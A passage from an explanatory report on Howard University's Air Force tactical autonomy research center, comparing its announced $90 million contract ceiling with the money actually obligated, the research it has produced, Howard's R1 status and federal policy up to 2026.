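Howard announced that it "will be awarded $18 million annually." The Air Force's release said the university "will receive $12 million per year for five years." The $6 million difference adds up to $30 million over the contract, the gap between the estimate and the ceiling. Howard's figure is less realistic because it treats the maximum as income, but the Air Force's "will receive" was also too strong. The Air Force had only estimated the $12 million, and it still had to place the orders and find the money for them.

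The confusion is understandable because the notice of January 19 calls the award a $90 million contract and doesn't use the word "ceiling". Officials at Howard and in the military told The EDU Ledger that it was the largest research contract ever awarded to an HBCU, presumably based on the same number. The U.S. Department of Education's *Fact Sheet* on federal support for HBCUs later described the center as "funded at" $90 million (and listed seven partners for Howard instead of eight).

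Center Maryland described the $2 million a year from each of two Pentagon offices as additional money, but the Air Force had told colleges in July that the total was $12 million a year. If the money was additional, the expected funding would be $16 million a year, or $80 million over five years, which is still below the ceiling.

Howard also said that a UARC's work typically grows and would bring "financial stability not possible through grants or donations." That has been true of some older centers, but they had many customers, which a new center has to win. Bruce Jones, Howard's vice president for research, was more cautious, saying that success over the five years "can lead to" the center staying at Howard in perpetuity. Students who joined the research were to be eligible for full funding up to a doctorate at any consortium school, though that too would presumably depend on what the Air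 Force ordered.

Even the lower estimate would be a large change for most members. If management took about $2.8 million of the $12 million each year, and the nine universities split the rest evenly, each would get about $1 million a year. The average defense award to an HBCU in the 2010s was $469,000, typically spread over three years. But the contract doesn't call for an even split, and a member whose proposals failed could get much less.

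## Setting up the institute and measuring it against its goals, 2023 to 2026

### The first year

Howard and AFRL held their first planning meeting on February 3, 2023. Program manager Tim Williams told Castrejon that the Air Force set out its expectations and asked what problems Howard foresaw. Williams thought security had to come first. Some applied military research is classified, so Howard would need a secure place to do it and clearances for the people involved. Both take a long time to get. The solicitation had let bidders put this off, so Howard had to do it after winning.

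The first task order paid for running the center. Bruce Jones, Howard's vice president for research, said it covered staffing, the organizational chart, finance, personnel, computing, equipment and facilities. It also covered regular contact with the Air Force and orientation sessions for staff and researchers. HigherGov estimates that the order supports an average of 14 full-time positions.

The Air Force also planned a board of advisers, led by the chief scientist and made up of senior officials from the service and the Defense Department. Howard's principal investigator and AFRL's technical contact would present the work to the board together. Williams said the Air Force would also hold the center to the seven "operational imperatives," Secretary Kendall's list of the service's most pressing needs.

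The center spent much of 2023 getting to know its partners. Its director visited Delaware State and Tougaloo in March, and in September the center met AFRL at Bowie State for a two-day technical exchange, according to the Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy. In December Sonya Smith, a mechanical and aerospace engineer, became interim executive director, the post Rawat had held at the time of the award. In April 2024 several members went to Eglin Air Force Base in Florida for what the institute called an "inaugural meeting" to start collaborative projects. The Air Force seems to have placed its first research order in 2023, but holding such a meeting 15 months into a five-year contract suggests a slow start.

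### How a project gets chosen

Members compete for research topics that come mostly from AFRL. Steven Rogers, AFRL's autonomy lead, and Juan Vasquez, the center's technical lead at the laboratory, gather the topics by asking AFRL's autonomy and AI researchers for problems they need solved. Howard circulates the list, and members send in proposals. AFRL staff then consult the technical contact for each topic and decide which proposals go ahead. If a partner wins, Howard passes the task order money to it.

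By 2025 the center was also advertising a process for defense offices to bring it work. The Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy's *Capabilities brief* (2025) lists four stages, starting with a planning session and ending with a request for a proposal and an award. In between, the researchers submit a white paper, a short outline of the idea, for review. This helps professors with heavy teaching loads, because a customer can turn down an idea before anyone writes a full proposal.

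Because AFRL picks the winners of its own topics, Howard can't simply give a weaker member a project to build up its laboratories.

### How much money has arrived

The Air Force expected to provide $12 million a year. By March 2026, a little over three years in, that would have come to about $37 million. The contract record in HigherGov shows that the Air Force had obligated $13.6 million. (The page's summary says $27.4 million, but that is the full value of the orders, and its own backlog figures confirm the lower number.)

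| Position in March 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected by then at $12 million a year | about $37 million |
| Full value of all task orders placed | $27.4 million |
| Obligated so far | $13.6 million |
| – for managing the center | $8.4 million |
| – for everything else, by subtraction | $5.2 million |
| Contract ceiling | $90 million |

The $14.2 million management order is on schedule. By February 2026, 60 percent of its term had passed and the Air Force had obligated 59 percent of the money. Research funding has fallen short. The expected funding would have left about $9 million a year for projects after management costs, but the actual amount has averaged about $1.7 million. More than 60 percent of the money obligated so far has gone to running the center.

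Some of this is normal for a new center, which has to hire people before it can do much research. But the Air Force would have to obligate another $46 million in less than two years to reach the expected $60 million by January 2028. Even if fully funded, all the existing orders would total less than half of the $60 million.

Audited spending is lower still, at $3.1 million in the year to June 2025. Howard University's *Consolidated Financial Statements and Reports and Schedules* (2025) shows $1,475,049 spent on tactical autonomy task orders and another $1,635,473 under the center's own name, presumably for the management order. If the second figure is complete, Howard was also spending well below the planned rate on management, perhaps because hiring took longer than expected.

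*Building the UARC*, an article published on Howard's news site, The Dig, while Smith was executive director, still puts the center's funding at $18 million a year. That is nearly six times the amount in the auditors' schedule for the year to June 2025.

Howard passed on $865,250, or 59 percent of the research money, to other institutions. Split evenly among the eight partners, that would be about $108,000 each. The average defense award to an HBCU in the 2010s was worth roughly $156,000 a year, so a typical partner has so far received less from the center than one year of an average award.

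### What research the center has produced

According to the 2025 brief, the center had more than 25 active task order projects in its second year. Howard's accounts for an overlapping period list only 12 lines of task order spending, ranging from $25,699 to $252,013. One line could cover several projects, so the two counts may be compatible. But 25 projects would have averaged about $59,000 each that year, which might pay for a graduate student and some of a professor's time.

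Other numbers in the brief describe the member universities more than the center. They include over 55 "associated" laboratories, over 90 research doctorates related to autonomy and $155 million in research. The $155 million covers all research at the nine universities, and other sponsors funded nearly all of it.

Published work is a better guide to what researchers have done, though it leaves out anything classified or restricted. The Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy's website lists five papers and three conference presentations from 2024 to 2026, including three papers that have yet to appear. The authors come from Howard, including the center's headquarters, and from Delaware State and Tougaloo.

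Three 2026 papers by Atul Rawal and N. Ahmed at headquarters, on causal learning and explainable AI, fit the Air Force's needs most closely. Most machine-learning systems learn which things tend to occur together. Causal learning is meant to identify which of them cause the others, and explainable AI is meant to show people why a system reached its answer. One of the papers applies both to drones' awareness of their surroundings. This bears directly on trust, since an operator who can see why a drone classified a vehicle as hostile is more likely to notice a mistake. The work doesn't provide the mathematical guarantees described as missing in the solicitation.

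R. Langrin and J. Blackstone of Howard presented a paper on drone communication at a military communications conference in October 2025. They combined two ways of moving data over unreliable networks. In delay-tolerant networking, a device stores a message until a connection returns. In named data networking, a device requests data by name, and any device with a copy can supply it. A gateway that handles both could help drones share information when an enemy jams their radios or they fly out of range, which is a practical part of getting platforms to collaborate.

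The rest of the list is harder to connect with tactical autonomy. Researchers at Delaware State published numerical methods for simulating electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of electrical activity in the brain. A second Delaware State project compared how the brain responds to music tuned to 432 and 440 hertz. Two presentations from Tougaloo used AI to classify short stretches of EEG, one of them aimed at Parkinson's disease. EEG could in principle show when a drone operator is overloaded, and reducing mental workload is one of the center's stated interests, but Parkinson's disease and musical tuning are only distantly related to that. These projects probably did more to train students than to help the Air Force, though training students is also one of the center's goals.

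None of the listed work shows a technology reaching military users, the result Coleman had ranked first. Three years is a short time for that, and the Air Force may have results it hasn't published.

Progress on facilities and people has been more visible. The Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy's *Year in Review 2025* (2025) reports that an autonomy laboratory opened at Norfolk State in October 2025, that more than 60 people attended the consortium's annual meeting at Jackson State, and that headquarters had two summer interns. The 2025 brief names a chief of security and lists classified research facilities with the date 2025, so Howard had at least begun to deal with Williams's first concern. The institute has also profiled Doron Reid, who returned to Howard for a doctorate with the center's support. His case shows that the promised student funding exists, but not how many students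 receive it.

### Howard reaches R1

Howard became an R1 university in February 2025. The Air Force had wanted one of the consortium's R2 members to reach R1 status within five years, so the center formally met that goal nearly three years early.

In 2023, Defense One's *To compete with China in STEM, Pentagon should invest in HBCUs* counted 146 R1 universities, none of them an HBCU. At the time, the Carnegie Classification assigned R1 status by comparing universities with one another. For 2025 it switched to fixed thresholds of $50 million a year in research spending and 70 research doctorates. Howard might also have qualified under the old method, but the new one gave it a clear target.

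It is hard to give the center much credit for the 2025 classification, which used data only up to fiscal 2023. Howard's fiscal year ended in June 2023, five months after the award, when the center was still hiring staff and visiting partners. Even its later spending is too small to have made the difference. Howard reported $93.3 million in research expenses in the year to June 2025. The center's $3.1 million would be about 3 percent of that even if all of it counted as research, and Howard would still be far above $50 million without the center's spending.

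This goal would have been met even if the Air Force had never created the center. The center may still have helped in ways that don't show up in the accounts, such as by attracting faculty, and it could help Howard stay in R1.

### Congress tries a more direct route

In December 2022, a month before the Air Force chose Howard, Congress passed the fiscal 2023 NDAA. Section 223 created a pilot program to help HBCUs and other minority-serving institutions reach R1 status. The section came from a bill by Senators Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican. Kevin Wilson of the American Society for Cell Biology wrote that the money could pay for faculty development, stipends, laboratory equipment and buildings. Jaret Riddick noted in Defense One that the ten-year program also called for "measurable milestones," because the Pentagon had never usefully measured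 what its earlier spending at HBCUs achieved.

The department took more than three years to open the competition. The Department of War's *Pilot Program to Increase Research Capacity at Historically Black Colleges and Universities* (2026), issued in February 2026 under the Defense Department's newer name, offered about $50 million from the fiscal 2025 budget. The department planned to award five grants of up to $10 million each over five years. R1 universities could not apply, so Howard, having reached R1 status, was ineligible. The other eight members could apply separately, but the rules ban subawards, so a winner can't share the money with its partners.

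One grant went to North Carolina A&T, which had been eligible to lead the Air Force center. According to HigherGov's *W911NF261A279* (2026), the university received $10 million for a five-year project, starting August 31, 2026, to build its defense research capacity in AI, autonomy, cyber resilience and quantum systems. The government obligated the full amount at the start. Howard's consortium of nine had taken three years to get $13.6 million, mostly for management. For a university that wants to build laboratories and hire people, the grant looks better than Howard's contract, though the contract gives researchers a military customer and could keep growing.

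Section 233 of the same act, which covered the whole department, gave the under secretary for research 180 days to report on ways to bring more HBCUs and minority-serving institutions into defense research, and another 180 days to report on progress. The text, reprinted in the National Academies' *A Plan to Promote Defense Research at Minority-Serving Institutions* (2024), closely follows the 2022 committee's advice. Congress wanted a strategy for long-term support and better data, including how often these colleges apply for and win defense money. It also wanted the department to consider giving extra credit to bids that include them as partners, and to look at whether each military service needed its own office for working with them.

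Congress was mostly asking for studies. It asked for measures that "may be implemented," so a department could satisfy the section by evaluating an option and rejecting it. When the National Academies published their 2024 plan, their second volume on the subject in just over two years, the pilot still had not opened.

### Federal policy since 2025

The federal government's turn against diversity programs in 2025 has had little documented effect on the contract, even though only HBCUs could lead the center.

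In 2023, one of the center's stated goals was to "grow and diversify" the pool of scientists and engineers. In the 2025 brief, the goal was only to "grow" it. No public explanation accompanied the change, but the new policy is the likely reason, given the timing. In March 2026, the contract description still included a plan to "increase and diversify" the pool of technical talent.

The center continued to receive funding, and its contract remained open. The center also kept its access to senior officials. Susan Davenport, the Air Force's chief digital and AI officer, visited its researchers at Tuskegee in August 2025.

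Policy toward HBCUs has also diverged from policy toward other minority-serving institutions. In February 2026 the Department of War's main research program for these colleges still covered both groups. The department's June solicitation, *Research and Education Program for Historically Black Colleges and Universities* (2026), names only HBCUs and tribal colleges in its title. The change doesn't affect Howard's center, which could give its funds only to HBCUs anyway. If anything, the Air Force spared the center a problem by leaving out the wider group in 2022.

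Research costs were another worry. In May 2025 the department moved to cap the overhead it pays universities on grants at 15 percent, but a federal court blocked the move. The cap would not have applied directly to Howard's center, which works under a procurement contract, and the 2026 pilot solicitation still provides for overhead.

The department's research priorities have also changed, though less obviously. The pilot solicitation lists six critical technology areas, including applied AI, but autonomy is no longer a separate area. Much of the center's work would fit under applied AI. The contract records do not make clear whether the new list has brought the center more orders or fewer.

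### Leadership, membership and the 2028 review

Smith became permanent executive director in May 2024, according to the Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy, and still held the post in August 2026. Daniel Eckhardt had taken over as the Air Force's program manager by August 2025.

The consortium's membership appears unchanged. A June 2026 video tour by the Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy covers eight campuses but not Florida Memorial. In August, however, the institute still described itself as a group of nine universities, so the omission probably doesn't mean that Florida Memorial had left.

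Howard's first five-year review should fall around January 2028, though neither the Defense Department nor Howard seems to have announced a date. The contract's ordering period ends on January 31 of that year, and any unused amount under the $90 million ceiling lapses then unless the Air Force extends the period. To continue, the center would therefore need both a favorable review and either an extension or a new contract from the Air Force.
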